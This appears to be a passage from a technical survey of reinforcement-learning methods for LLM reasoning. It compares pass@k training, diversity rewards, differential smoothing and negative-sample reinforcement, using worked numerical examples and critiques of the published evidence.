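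Pass@k Training scored higher than the base model on every test. On ARC-AGI-1 and KORBench, Pass@1 Training lowered pass@k slightly, so the whole gain over the base model came from the change of objective. On Enigmata, Pass@1 Training accounted for most of the gain. It raised the 32B model's pass@k by 34.4 points, and Pass@k Training added only 1.4 more.

The difference was similarly small for an internal version of ByteDance's Seed1.5-VL-Small, which also takes images as input. On two image-based reasoning tests, its average pass@k was 76.4% before training, 78.9% after Pass@1 Training and 80.0% after Pass@k Training.

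Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues also measured the gain over a base model in *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (2026). They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct for pass@8 in five runs of 500 steps, updating only small added matrices in each layer. On the MATH500 benchmark, pass@8 rose from 83.8% to 85.5%, a gain of 1.65 ± 0.49 points.

These are real gains over the base model, but they were measured with only a few attempts per problem. Takashiro and colleagues ran the experiments that go up to k = 256, but they compared training methods only with one another, so no one has yet shown that pass@k training raises coverage.

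### How improving pass@k can lower pass@1

In the runs by Barakat and colleagues, pass@1 fell from 70.1% to 67.7% while pass@8 rose. On any single problem, both metrics increase with the success rate p, so the conflict appears only when training adds up the gradients of different problems, which all change the same parameters.

Two problems interfere negatively if a small update that raises the success rate on one lowers it on the other. Let J<sub>1</sub> and J<sub>k</sub> be the average pass@1 and pass@k over all problems. Barakat and colleagues define the agreement of problem q as the dot product

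$$a_q = \nabla p_q \cdot \nabla J_1$$

If the agreement is negative, improving problem q tends to lower average pass@1. Multiplying each problem's agreement by its pass@k factor and averaging shows how the two overall gradients relate:

$$\nabla J_k \cdot \nabla J_1 = \mathbb{E}_q\big[\,k(1-p_q)^{k-1}\,a_q\,\big]$$

When this number is negative, a small enough step along the pass@k gradient raises pass@k and lowers pass@1.

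Problems A and B from the start, with success rates of 0.30 and 0.02, illustrate this. Suppose the model has two parameters and ∇p is (1, 0) for A and (−0.6, 0.3) for B. The average pass@1 gradient is (0.2, 0.15), and the agreement is 0.2 for A and −0.075 for B. Training for pass@1 gives both problems the same factor, so the average agreement is positive and training works as intended. At k = 8, the factors are 0.66 for A and 6.9 for B, and the weighted average is about −0.19.

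| | A | B | Mean pass@1 | Mean pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the step | 0.300 | 0.020 | 0.160 | 0.546 |
| After a step of size 0.01 for pass@8 | 0.282 | 0.034 | 0.158 | 0.585 |

The dot product is symmetric, so if it is negative, a small step to raise pass@1 also lowers pass@8. This is one way ordinary training can narrow coverage.

Negative agreement on some problems is necessary for a conflict, but it is not sufficient. The problems with negative agreement also need enough weight to outweigh the others, which happens most easily when they are the hard ones. Barakat and colleagues prove that a conflict must arise above a certain k if every strongly interfering problem has a success rate of at most ε and every other problem has one of at least δ, with ε below δ. The threshold is

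$$k^* = 1 + \frac{\log\dfrac{(1-s)\,G^2}{s\,m}}{\log\dfrac{1-\varepsilon}{1-\delta}}$$

Here s is the share of strongly interfering problems, −m is the highest agreement among them, and G<sup>2</sup> bounds the average squared size of the log-probability gradients. For example, with s = 0.1, G<sup>2</sup>/m = 10, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.5, the threshold is about 8. Barakat and colleagues acknowledge that real problems may not separate neatly into these two groups.

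They measured agreement on MATH problems with two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. For the 8B Llama model, they used 86 problems with success rates below 0.10 and 464 with success rates above 0.85. Agreement was mostly negative on the hard problems and mostly positive on the easy ones. The plain average was positive, but applying the pass@k factors made it negative. The other model, a 7B Qwen, gave the same result. This selection leaves out every problem of medium difficulty, and the measurements cover only the last hidden layer. These results show that a conflict can occur, but not how often it would with an ordinary training set.

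The five training runs are better evidence, and their gradients covered all the trainable parameters. The cosine between the two gradients started at 0.03, was negative by step 125 and reached −0.25 by step 500, while pass@1 kept falling. Walder and Karkhanis did not measure interference, but their losses of 2 to 4 points in pass@1 fit the same explanation. On ARC-AGI-1, however, training for pass@8 raised pass@1 too, so a loss is not inevitable.

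### The case for treating pass@k as a diagnostic only

Pass@k may be a good measure of exploration without being a good training objective. On each problem, its gradient is parallel to the pass@1 gradient, so training on pass@k has the same effect as giving each problem its own learning rate. The gradient contains no information about which new solutions to try, and it treats all correct rollouts for a problem alike, even if one uses a rare method and the rest use a common one.

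The signal also disappears where exploration is most needed. If a group contains no correct rollout, every weight is zero, whatever the value of k. The factor k(1 − p)<sup>k−1</sup> is largest when p is close to zero, but it multiplies a gradient that itself shrinks towards zero. If a single logit controlled the success rate, the gradient of pass@k with respect to that logit would be

$$k\,p\,(1-p)^k$$

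This peaks at p = 1/(k + 1), or 0.11 for k = 8, and falls to zero on either side. At p = 0.001, it is about 2% of the maximum, so a model that has settled on one wrong answer gets almost no help from the change of objective.

On easier problems, the signal fades once the model can solve a problem within k attempts, even if a single attempt still often fails. A user who wants one reliable answer would prefer training to continue. On this view, developers should use pass@k to detect when exploration has failed, then fix it with a method that finds new correct answers.

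### The proponents' reply

Supporters of pass@k training can accept that the pass@k and pass@1 gradients are parallel on each problem and still reject the conclusion, because training follows the sum of the gradients over many problems. Pass@k weights the problems differently, which changes the direction of that sum. The work on prompt interference shows that the change can be large enough for pass@k training to lower pass@1.

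Neither pass@1 nor pass@k training gets a signal from groups without a correct rollout. Yet in the runs by Walder and Karkhanis, pass@1 training found correct answers to far fewer ARC-AGI-1 training problems. Pass@k training differs in how strongly the model learns from the first rare successes compared with common ones. Because problems share the model's parameters, learning from those rare successes may then make others possible.

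Chen and colleagues add that variety can increase without a separate reward for it in the objective. On puzzles, policy entropy stayed high under Pass@k Training and began to rise around step 200, but fell to a low level under Pass@1 Training. On mazes, Pass@k Training also led the model to give more varied wrong answers. To test whether rewarding wrong rollouts was enough by itself, they gave a random 10%, 30% or 50% of them the reward for a correct answer. This lowered both pass@1 and pass@k, and more so at higher percentages.

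They trace much of the benefit to how Pass@k Training handles easy problems. When they removed the updates on easy problems from Pass@1 Training, the model improved for longer but still reached a plateau. When they instead reduced those updates gradually as the success rate rose, as Pass@k Training does, the model avoided the plateau.

The reply shows that reweighting problems can help, but not that pass@k is the best source of the weights. Chen and colleagues also tried a mixture of pass@1 and pass@k advantages, in which the pass@k share grows with the group's success rate, and it beat Pass@k Training on both pass@1 and pass@8. But Thrampoulidis and colleagues calculated that, unless k is small compared with n, this mixture is almost the same as multiplying the GRPO advantages by 1 − c/n, which doesn't involve pass@k. Kimi 1.5, a reasoning model, was trained with a similar rule that sampled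 problems more often the lower their success rate was. A trial of pass@k training should therefore compare it with the simpler 1 − c/n weighting.

### Switching k during training

A developer can also start by training for pass@k and finish by training for pass@1. Walder and Karkhanis trained with k = 8 for 1,500 steps, then switched to k = 1. The final model had about the same pass@1 as one trained for pass@1 throughout, and a higher pass@k at every larger k they tested, up to 16.

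Chen and colleagues followed Pass@k Training with a stage of Pass@1 Training. On Enigmata, this raised the 7B model from 17.9% to 30.8% in pass@1 and from 29.8% to 40.6% in pass@k. The 32B model gained much less, from 44.5% to 46.8% in pass@1 and from 57.4% to 57.9% in pass@k. The "Crypto" puzzles explain part of the difference. The second stage raised the 7B model's pass@1 on these puzzles from 14.0% to 96.9%, whereas the 32B model reached 95.8% with Pass@1 Training alone. A fair test of the two-stage order also needs a Pass@1 Training run with the same total number of steps.

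They also tried choosing the objective separately for each problem, using pass@1 advantages for the half of the problems with the highest entropy and pass@k advantages for the rest. This improved both scores over either objective alone.

A final pass@1 stage could bring back the narrowing, because it resumes training on problems the model already solves. Developers who use one should therefore measure pass@256 both at the switch to pass@1 and on the final checkpoint.

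## Rewarding rare and different correct answers

Pass@k training treats all correct rollouts for a problem alike, so it does not reward a model for keeping a second method once the first one works. Diversity rewards give some rollouts more credit than others. They vary mainly in what they count as different: text the model was unlikely to write, a final answer it has rarely produced, or a solution with a different meaning or strategy.

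The example below compares them on a group of eight rollouts for a problem whose correct answer is 42. Each log-probability covers the whole rollout, so a lower value means a less likely text.

| Rollout | Final answer | Method | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42 | Algebra | −80 |
| 2 | 42 | Algebra | −90 |
| 3 | 42 | Algebra, unusual wording | −100 |
| 4 | 42 | Geometry | −150 |
| 5 | 17 | | −85 |
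| 6 | 17 | | −95 |
| 7 | 17 | | −110 |
| 8 | 5 | | −160 |

Plain GRPO gives each of the first four rollouts an advantage of +1 and each of the others −1.

### Low probability under the model

He, Fried and Welleck (2025), in *Rewarding the Unlikely*, studied proofs in Lean, a formal language whose checker accepts only complete proofs, so lucky guesses cannot inflate pass@k at large k. They trained DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT with plain GRPO and tested it on 200 held-out theorems with up to 512 attempts at each. Compared with the base model, the trained model's pass@k was clearly higher up to k = 16 but lower at large k.

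He et al. examined which correct rollouts become more likely during GRPO training. They took the 32 training rollouts for each of the first 800 problems and ranked each group by probability under the base model. By the end of training, the correct rollouts that ranked highest had often become more likely, while those that ranked lowest almost never had. They call this rank bias. Training had sampled and rewarded all of these correct rollouts, so a failure to sample rare solutions cannot explain the pattern. The GRPO objective does not favour likely rollouts either, so they suspect the optimizer.

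Rank bias limits coverage, because pass@k at large k can rise noticeably only through problems the model rarely solves. Their remedy, the unlikeliness reward, reduces the reward for likely correct rollouts:

$$r_i = R_i\left(1 - \beta_{\text{rank}}\,\frac{G - \mathrm{rank}_i}{G}\right)$$

R<sub>i</sub> is 1 for a correct rollout and 0 for a wrong one. The rank runs from 1 for the most likely rollout in the group to G for the least likely, and β<sub>rank</sub> is 0.25. In the example, the four correct rollouts have ranks 1, 3, 5 and 7. Their rewards are 0.78, 0.84, 0.91 and 0.97, which GRPO turns into advantages of +0.78, +0.92, +1.06 and +1.21. Each wrong rollout gets an advantage of −0.99. The method skips groups that are entirely right or entirely wrong, so it never updates the model based on rarity alone.

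He and colleagues found that training on each batch of rollouts more than once was a second remedy. The first pass pushes correct rollouts that the model already found likely past the clipping limit, so the unlikely ones dominate the next pass. Two or three passes improved pass@k at large k, but training became unstable at four. Each pass took about 70 seconds, on top of the 120 seconds for writing and checking the proofs. Jin and colleagues had found the opposite on ordinary mathematics, where more updates per batch lowered pass@64. The results may differ because the Lean runs with extra passes also used a stronger penalty for moving away from the base model (β = 0.10 instead of 0.02).

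The number of training theorems solved at least once in 32 attempts gives a rough comparison. Each run went through its 9,600 theorems only once, so the model had not trained on a theorem before attempting it.

| Training | Theorems solved |
|---|---|
| None (base model) | 7,707 |
| Plain GRPO | 7,860 |
| Two passes, stronger penalty | 8,008 |
| Unlikeliness reward, stronger penalty | 8,023 |
| Unlikeliness reward, two passes, stronger penalty | 8,065 |

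A control run with only the stronger penalty stopped pass@k from falling on the held-out theorems but did not raise it substantially above the base model. The reward and the extra passes therefore contribute too. Their effects overlap, because using both solved only 42 more theorems than using the reward alone.

In a larger run on 11,000 theorems, the combined recipe raised pass@128 on the 200 held-out theorems from the base model's 83.1% to 88.8%, a gain of about 11 theorems. On miniF2F, a standard benchmark of competition problems in Lean, pass@128 rose from 49.2% to 50.6%, or about three problems. Coverage therefore rose, at least on theorems similar to the training set. But much of the rise may not be due to the unlikeliness reward. DeepSeek's own version of the prover, trained with GRPO on other data, reached 87.5% and 51.2%, and there was no plain GRPO run on the same 11,000 theorems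 for comparison. The proofs also had at most 512 tokens, far fewer than the answers of current reasoning models.

### Rare final answers

On ordinary mathematics problems, the checker tests only the final answer, and the model usually produces few different answers. Song, Kempe and Munos (2025), in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, counted fewer than 50 per problem on average, even over many samples. A training program can therefore count how often each answer appears.

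They first used such tallies to study plain GRPO on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B. Over the whole run, they counted how many training problems GRPO had solved at least once and compared this with how many the original base model solved with the same number of samples. GRPO led early but eventually solved fewer problems. It also produced fewer distinct answers to the problems it had not yet solved. Those problems contribute no reward signal, so the loss of variety must have come from updates on other problems. This is more direct evidence of drift through shared parameters than Zhou's results on held-out problems.

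Their first remedy adds a bonus to the advantage, multiplied by a coefficient, that shrinks as the model repeats an answer:

$$b(x,a) = \min\left\{1,\ \sqrt{\frac{1}{N(x,a)}}\right\}$$

N(x, a) is the number of times the model has given answer a to problem x during training. The update leaves out the tokens of the final answer, so the model can't earn the bonus just by putting a new answer after the same reasoning.

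With this bonus, the model solved more training problems but did not consistently improve on test problems. Song and colleagues suspect that returning to answers already known to be wrong harms generalization. They therefore subtract a baseline from the bonus, either the average bonus of the other rollouts or a constant. With a constant of 0.5, an answer's reward rises if the answer has appeared fewer than four times in training and falls if it has appeared more than four times. They give no bonus to a group with only correct answers, since the baseline would otherwise penalize some of them.

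The second remedy ignores history and penalizes duplicates within the current group of n rollouts:

$$b_i = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j\neq i}\mathbf{1}[a_i = a_j]$$

For the example group, suppose that training has now seen the answer 42 sixteen times, 17 twenty-five times and 5 once.

| Answer | Count bonus | Minus the others' average | Minus 0.5 | Duplicate penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 (correct) | 0.25 | −0.09 | −0.25 | −0.375 |
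| 17 | 0.20 | −0.14 | −0.30 | −0.25 |
| 5 | 1.00 | +0.77 | +0.50 | 0 |

Only the rare wrong answer gains relative to the rest. The four correct rollouts share one final answer, so they get the same bonus whether they use geometry or algebra. The duplicate penalty is largest for the correct answer because it is the most common. These rewards are designed for problems the model hasn't solved yet, where the right answer may be one it hasn't tried.

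Across three runs per setting, both remedies generally improved on GRPO's pass@k on MATH500, AMC23 and two years of AIME, up to k = 32. The count bonus with a constant baseline solved more training problems, while the duplicate penalty kept pass@k higher at larger k late in training. But a model could maximize the count bonus by giving the same rarely seen answer in every rollout, or avoid the duplicate penalty by cycling through the same eight wrong answers.

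Most of the added variety was in wrong answers. In groups of eight, the duplicate penalty raised the number of distinct answers from 4.8 to 5.4 on unsolved problems but left it at 2.3 on solved ones. Such variety helps only if some of the new answers are right. The test results compare training methods with one another, not with the base model, and stop at k = 32, so they don't show whether either remedy preserves coverage.

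Song and colleagues also analyse a simplified model in which K possible chains of reasoning lead to m final answers. In the worst case, the reward lost while searching grows with K, even if m is small. If seeing an answer once reveals every chain that leads to it, the loss depends on m instead. Real models generalize far less than this, so the theorem explains why counting answers could work but doesn't predict how well. Counting answers also has no obvious equivalent for proofs or programs, which have no short final answer to count.

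### Different meaning or strategy

Telling geometry from algebra requires something that reads the solutions. A simple version of such a reward has a model sort the correct rollouts into classes, by meaning or by strategy, and divides each rollout's reward by the size of its class:

$$r_i = \frac{R_i}{m_i}$$

Here m<sub>i</sub> is the number of correct rollouts in the same class as rollout i. In the example, the three algebra solutions each get 1/3 and the geometry solution gets 1. After GRPO's normalization, the advantages are +0.26 for algebra, +2.32 for geometry and −0.77 for the wrong rollouts. Rollout 3 no longer benefits from its unusual wording, as it did under the unlikeliness reward.

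*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) introduces DARLING, a method that jointly rewards an answer's quality and how much it differs from the others. In the chat experiments, the researchers trained models of 8 and 70 billion parameters on 10,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. Among the methods tested, DARLING had the highest win rates on two chat benchmarks and the most variety in both meaning and wording. It also had a better tradeoff between quality and variety than GRPO across the sampling temperatures tested. These results are encouraging for open-ended writing, but win rates and variety scores do not measure coverage.

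The judge adds computation and a new source of error. Comparing every pair in a group of 16 rollouts takes 120 judgements, or 3,840 per update with 32 problems, although comparing only the correct rollouts reduces the number. If the judge labels a change of notation as a new strategy, the model is rewarded for it and can learn to vary its notation instead of its strategy.

### Problems with few successes

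F-GRPO, a 2026 method by Plyusov and colleagues, counts successes instead of comparing solutions. As Jia and colleagues describe it, the method multiplies every advantage in a group by

$$\left(1-\frac{c}{G}\right)^{\gamma}$$

where c of G rollouts are correct and γ sets the strength. With eight rollouts and γ = 1, the advantage of a correct rollout changes from 2.65 to 2.32 when it is the only success, from 1.00 to 0.50 when there are four, and from 0.38 to 0.05 when there are seven. All correct rollouts in a group get the same treatment, so the method favours rarely solved problems but not rare solutions to them.

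At γ = 1, this is the 1 − c/n weighting suggested earlier as a baseline for pass@k training. It needs no judge and no record of past answers, so it is also a low-overhead baseline for diversity rewards.

Jia and colleagues added the weighting to GSPO, the GRPO variant that clips whole answers, and trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. On AIME 2024, pass@1 was 40.2% with the weighting and 41.3% without it, and pass@16 was 73.3% either way. The benchmark has only 30 problems, so these results don't rule out a benefit. Jia and colleagues warn that rewards based on difficulty, pass@k or diversity can all pull training away from optimizing pass@1.

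### Differential smoothing

The unlikeliness reward changes only the rewards of correct rollouts. Differential smoothing, the method that Gai and colleagues propose, also changes the treatment of wrong ones, in the opposite direction:

$$A_i' = A_i + \begin{cases} -\gamma_p \log \pi_{\text{old}}(o_i\mid q) & \text{if rollout } i \text{ is correct} \\ +\gamma_n \log \pi_{\text{old}}(o_i\mid q) & \text{if it is wrong} \end{cases}$$

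Log-probabilities are negative, so every correct rollout gains and every wrong one loses. In both groups, the least likely rollout changes most. With both coefficients at 0.01, the value used for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the correct rollouts in the example get +1.80, +1.90, +2.00 and +2.50, and the wrong ones get −1.85, −1.95, −2.10 and −2.60.

The argument for treating the two kinds differently is that variety is useful only among correct answers. An ordinary entropy bonus also spreads probability over the wrong ones. If training fully maximized the modified reward minus β times the divergence from the base model, and knew every correct solution, the new probability of an answer y would be

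$$\pi'(y) \propto \begin{cases} \pi_{\text{base}}(y)^{\,1-\gamma_p/\beta}\; e^{1/\beta} & \text{if } y \text{ is correct} \\ \pi_{\text{base}}(y)^{\,1+\gamma_n/\beta} & \text{if } y \text{ is wrong} \end{cases}$$

The earlier problem had a common correct solution X (probability 0.09) and a rare one Y (0.01). Suppose the remaining 0.90 is now split evenly among 90 wrong answers, e<sup>1/β</sup> is still 10, and both coefficients are half of β.

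| Reward | X | Y | All wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.474 | 0.053 | 0.474 |
| Entropy bonus on all answers | 0.231 | 0.077 | 0.692 |
| Bonus on correct answers only | 0.612 | 0.204 | 0.184 |
| Bonus on correct answers, penalty on wrong ones | 0.733 | 0.244 | 0.022 |

Both versions of the bonus reduce X's lead over Y from 9:1 to 3:1. The ordinary entropy bonus also lowers accuracy, because it spreads probability over all answers, and far more of them are wrong than correct.

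Part of smoothing's higher success rate comes from a larger total reward for being correct. Rewarding correctness alone with e<sup>1/β</sup> = 40 would also give a success rate of 0.816, the same as in the third row, but the ratio of X to Y would still be nine to one. A fair comparison therefore has to hold the distance from the base model fixed, as Theorem 3.4 in the paper does.

That theorem contains an inequality that points the wrong way. Gai and colleagues measure the concentration of a model's correct answers by

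$$\sigma(\pi) = \frac{\sum_{y\ \text{correct}}\pi(y)^2 - C(\pi)^2}{C(\pi)^2}$$

where C is the total probability of a correct answer. In the table, σ is −0.18 for the first row and −0.375 for the other three, so a lower value means a more even split, and the paper itself equates lower values with greater diversity. Yet the theorem states that smoothing has a σ at least as high as the entropy bonus, which would make it at most equally diverse. The surrounding text claims the reverse.

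The proof doesn't support either claimed difference. It gives the two methods the same ratio of γ to β, so they split probability among correct answers identically, as in the second and third rows. The lemmas then compare only correctness. Together, they show that smoothing can match the entropy bonus in diversity and be at least as accurate, without moving further from the base model. This is useful, but the theorem assumes that training has found every correct solution, so it doesn't address solutions that small groups never sample.

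The method can also affect groups without a correct rollout. Ordinary advantages in these groups are zero, but the formula as written makes them all negative, so training lowers the probability of every sampled error. For a 1,000-token answer with an average log-probability of −0.1 per token and γ<sub>n</sub> = 0.01, the added penalty is 1. In a group of eight with one success, adding 1 to the penalty on each of the seven wrong rollouts would raise their combined penalty from 2.65 to about 9.65. Some of the benefit may therefore come from stronger penalties on errors rather than from variety among correct answers.

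An ablation is consistent with both effects. Changing only the correct rollouts improved on GRPO mainly at larger k, changing only the wrong ones improved on it at every k tested, and changing both worked best.

### The comparison with the base model

Gai and colleagues tested the method on Countdown with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and on mathematics with four models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Compared with GRPO, smoothing raised pass@k on Countdown by about 4% at every k tested. Across five mathematics benchmarks, it raised pass@1 by 0.2 to 2.9 points and pass@64 by 0.5 to 6.7 points.

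They also report one comparison with the base model that extends to a much larger k than most studies use. The table shows differences from the base model in percentage points.

| k | GRPO | Differential smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +9.49 | +12.73 |
| 16 | +7.45 | +7.41 |
| 128 | +10.25 | +9.81 |
| 512 | +9.11 | +9.65 |
| 1,024 | +5.14 | +6.81 |
| 2,048 | +0.71 | +3.98 |
| 3,072 | −1.44 | +2.67 |
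| 4,096 | −2.58 | +1.91 |
| 8,192 | −3.80 | +1.60 |

If the result is reliable, smoothing raised coverage, while plain GRPO eventually reduced it. The paper does not report the task, model, or number of problems or training runs behind these figures. It mentions three seeds only for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, whose evaluation used 128 answers per problem, too few for this table.

The strength of the evidence in the last row depends on the missing details. On a benchmark of 500 problems, 1.60 points would be a net gain of eight problems. Gaining eight and losing none would be strong evidence of improvement (p = 0.008 in a sign test), but gaining 20 and losing 12 would not (p of about 0.2). The table also omits the share of answers that hit the token limit or had an unreadable format, either of which could lower the base model's score.

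The pattern is also unusual. Yue and colleagues found that base models overtook their trained versions once k reached the tens or hundreds, but here plain GRPO led the base model by more than 10 points at k = 128 and fell behind only after k = 2,048. Smoothing was slightly behind GRPO at k = 16 and k = 128. The result should be repeated on a named benchmark with several training runs before anyone relies on it.

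### Tests against other methods

Gai and colleagues compared smoothing with Pass@k Training at k = 4 and with the unlikeliness reward, on Countdown and on mathematics with Ministral-8B-Instruct. Smoothing did best at every k tested. On mathematics, Pass@k Training slightly raised pass@64 relative to GRPO but lowered pass@1. On Countdown, Pass@k Training collapsed for k = 2, 3 and 4.

The Countdown runs used only five rollouts per problem, which the researchers suspect caused the collapse. At k = 4, a group of five provides no training signal once two rollouts are correct. The runs show that smoothing works with small groups, but they are a poor test of pass@k training, which needs groups much larger than k.

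A similar problem affects the comparison with the unlikeliness reward. The researchers tried six values of its coefficient, β<sub>rank</sub>, on Countdown. The smallest, 0.05, worked best, and accuracy fell to zero at 0.15 and above. He et al. had trained stably at 0.25, but they used 32 rollouts per problem and a penalty 100 times as strong for moving away from the base model. The coefficient evidently does not transfer between setups. An independent comparison would need to tune both methods with more rollouts per problem and measure pass@k beyond 64.

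### Where diversity rewards go wrong

Low probability is only a rough sign that an answer contains a new idea. In the example, rollout 3 uses the same algebra as rollout 1, but the unlikeliness reward and differential smoothing both give it more credit because its wording is unusual. A model can word the same argument in many ways, so training may make its phrasing more varied without helping it solve any more problems. The number of distinct texts is therefore weak evidence of success. He et al. report that their reward increased the number of unique proofs, but their held-out pass@k results are stronger evidence that it worked.

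The probability of a whole answer also falls with length, because each extra token multiplies it by another probability below 1. At an average log-probability of −0.1 per token and γ<sub>p</sub> = 0.01, smoothing adds 1 to the advantage of a correct 1,000-token answer and 2 to that of a correct 2,000-token answer, whatever their content. Longer wrong answers get a larger penalty, so the net effect on length depends on how often the model succeeds. The unlikeliness reward has the same bias towards long correct answers, but limits it by using ranks. Dividing the log-probability by the number of tokens would remove the direct incentive for length, but would also change which solutions count as rare. A developer using either method should track the length of correct and wrong answers separately.

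Some problems have only one practical route to the answer. If all four correct rollouts in the example had used algebra, the class-based reward would give each of them 1/4, and GRPO's normalization would turn the rewards back into +1 and −1, the same values as without the class-based reward. The probability-based methods would still reward some correct rollouts more than others, but only for wording or length. Reading the correct rollouts from a few dozen groups before training can show whether most problems are like this. If nearly all the correct rollouts follow the same route, weighting problems by their success count is a better method to try, and it takes less compute.

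## Learning more from wrong answers than from right ones

When Gai and colleagues tested each part of differential smoothing separately, changing only the treatment of wrong rollouts improved on GRPO at every k. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, trained models on wrong rollouts alone. Researchers had disagreed about whether wrong answers were worth learning from. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) cites earlier work that updates only on successful actions, and other work in which lowering the probability of bad answers shifted it to good ones faster than supervised training on good ones did.

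### Two halves of one objective

If a correct rollout earns +1 and a wrong one −1, the expected reward on a problem q is

$$J = \sum_{o\ \text{correct}}\pi_\theta(o\mid q)\;-\sum_{o\ \text{wrong}}\pi_\theta(o\mid q)$$

Zhu and colleagues define positive sample reinforcement as training on only the first sum, which discards the wrong rollouts, and negative sample reinforcement as training on only the second, which discards the correct ones. Their third method, Weighted-REINFORCE, keeps both sums but multiplies the first by λ = 0.1.

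With exact gradients, all three methods would do the same thing. The first sum is the success rate p and the second is 1 − p, so raising one is the same as lowering the other. The weighted objective is λp − (1 − p) = (1 + λ)p − 1, which also rises only with p. The methods differ in practice because training estimates the gradient from a few rollouts, averages over answers of different lengths, and makes several clipped updates per batch.

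The table shows how differently they weight a group of eight rollouts. Each entry gives the total weight for raising the probability of correct rollouts, then the total weight for lowering the probability of wrong ones.

| Correct rollouts | Plain GRPO | Positive only | Negative only | Weighted-REINFORCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 8 | 0 / 8 |
| 1 | 2.65 / 2.65 | 1 / 0 | 0 / 7 | 0.1 / 7 |
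| 4 | 4 / 4 | 4 / 0 | 0 / 4 | 0.4 / 4 |
| 7 | 2.65 / 2.65 | 7 / 0 | 0 / 1 | 0.7 / 1 |
| 8 | 0 / 0 | 8 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0.8 / 0 |

Negative-only training updates the model most on problems it fails and stops once it no longer makes mistakes, which should limit overtraining. It also learns from groups without a correct rollout. Positive-only training updates the model least on problems it fails and keeps updating on problems it has already mastered. Weighted-REINFORCE is close to negative-only training. It gives a lone success far less weight than GRPO (0.1 instead of 2.65), so it relies much more on penalizing errors than on reinforcing rare successes.

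### What a penalty does to the next token

Zhu and colleagues explain the effect of a penalty through the logits at a single position. If a wrong answer contains token y, the update changes the logit of each token a in proportion to

$$\Delta z_a \propto \begin{cases} -\pi(y)\,\big(1-\pi(y)\big) & \text{if } a = y \\ +\pi(a)\,\pi(y) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The table shows the result of penalizing each one with a step size of 1.

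| Penalized token | Logit changes | Probabilities afterwards | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.898 |
| Likely token | −0.24, +0.18, +0.06 | 0.50, 0.38, 0.11 | 0.960 |
| Middle token | +0.18, −0.21, +0.03 | 0.67, 0.23, 0.10 | 0.829 |
| Rare token | +0.06, +0.03, −0.09 | 0.61, 0.30, 0.09 | 0.874 |

Penalizing the likely token spreads probability over the alternatives, while penalizing the rare token sharpens the distribution, as the covariance identity predicts. The distribution sharpens because most of the probability the rare token loses goes to the token that was already most likely.

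The formula gives too small a penalty for rare tokens. Jin and colleagues show that the importance ratio in the training objective removes the factor π(y) at the first update on a batch. Without that factor, penalizing the rare token changes the logits by +0.6, +0.3 and −0.9, and penalizing the likely one changes them by −0.4, +0.3 and +0.1.

The model samples the rare token less often, which offsets the larger change. If all three tokens led to wrong answers equally often, the average change in every logit would be zero. Penalties therefore broaden the distribution where the model's preferred token leads to errors more often than its alternatives do, which should be more common on hard problems. They sharpen it where errors come mostly from unlikely tokens, which should be more common on easy problems.

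In Zhu and colleagues' runs on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the broadening and sharpening roughly balanced under negative-only training, and entropy stayed close to the base model's. Entropy fell quickly under positive-only training, with GRPO and PPO in between.

They also argue that penalizing wrong answers preserves what the model already knows. A token with a probability of 0.99 hardly changes when it appears in a wrong answer, because the update is scaled by 1 − π(y), which is only 0.01, so the model keeps its ordinary grammar. The other tokens gain probability in proportion to what they already had, so nonsense tokens gain very little, unlike under an entropy bonus.

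### Why penalties cannot supply a missing answer

The same proportionality limits what negative-only training can find. Suppose a model gives one common error on a problem with probability 0.88, and penalties reduce this to 0.10. If the remaining answers keep their relative proportions, each becomes 7.5 times as likely. The table shows the effect for three starting success rates.

| Success rate before | Success rate after | pass@256 before | pass@256 after |
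|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.994 | 1.000 |
| 0.001 | 0.0075 | 0.23 | 0.85 |
| 0.000001 | 0.0000075 | 0.0003 | 0.0019 |

When the correct answer starts with a probability of 0.02, the model becomes much more accurate without training on any correct answers, although its coverage has little room to rise. Coverage rises most at 0.001, where the correct answer is slightly too rare to appear reliably in 256 samples. At one in a million, almost all the probability taken from penalized errors goes to other errors, and the correct answer is still too rare to sample in practice. Training could penalize those other errors too, but a long answer can go wrong in far too many ways for training to eliminate each one.

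Keeping the proportions fixed also gives rare answers slightly too much probability, because a penalty raises the logits of likely alternatives more than those of unlikely ones. Zhu and colleagues accept this limit and describe the method as a way to refine existing knowledge, best suited to models that already have strong reasoning ability.

### Results up to k = 256

They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the 7,500 problems of the MATH training set, with eight rollouts per problem. For evaluation, they sampled 256 answers per problem at temperature 0.6. The table gives pass@1 and pass@256 as percentages.

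| Model | MATH | AIME 2025 | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 63.2 / 96.9 | 6.1 / 46.7 | 41.0 / 100 |
| GRPO | 76.3 / 95.5 | 10.3 / 50.0 | 61.7 / 97.5 |
| PPO | 76.6 / 96.3 | 8.5 / 43.3 | 62.0 / 97.5 |
| Positive only | 74.1 / 91.2 | 11.6 / 43.3 | 62.6 / 92.5 |
| Negative only | 75.7 / 96.9 | 10.0 / 53.3 | 60.9 / 100 |
| Weighted-REINFORCE | 76.6 / 96.7 | 10.6 / 56.7 | 62.0 / 97.5 |

Training only on wrong answers achieved almost all of GRPO's gain in single-answer accuracy (pass@1) on MATH without losing coverage. Training only on right answers gave a similar pass@1, but its pass@k was lower than the base model's from k = 4 onwards, and at k = 256 it solved about 285 fewer of the 5,000 test problems than the base model did.

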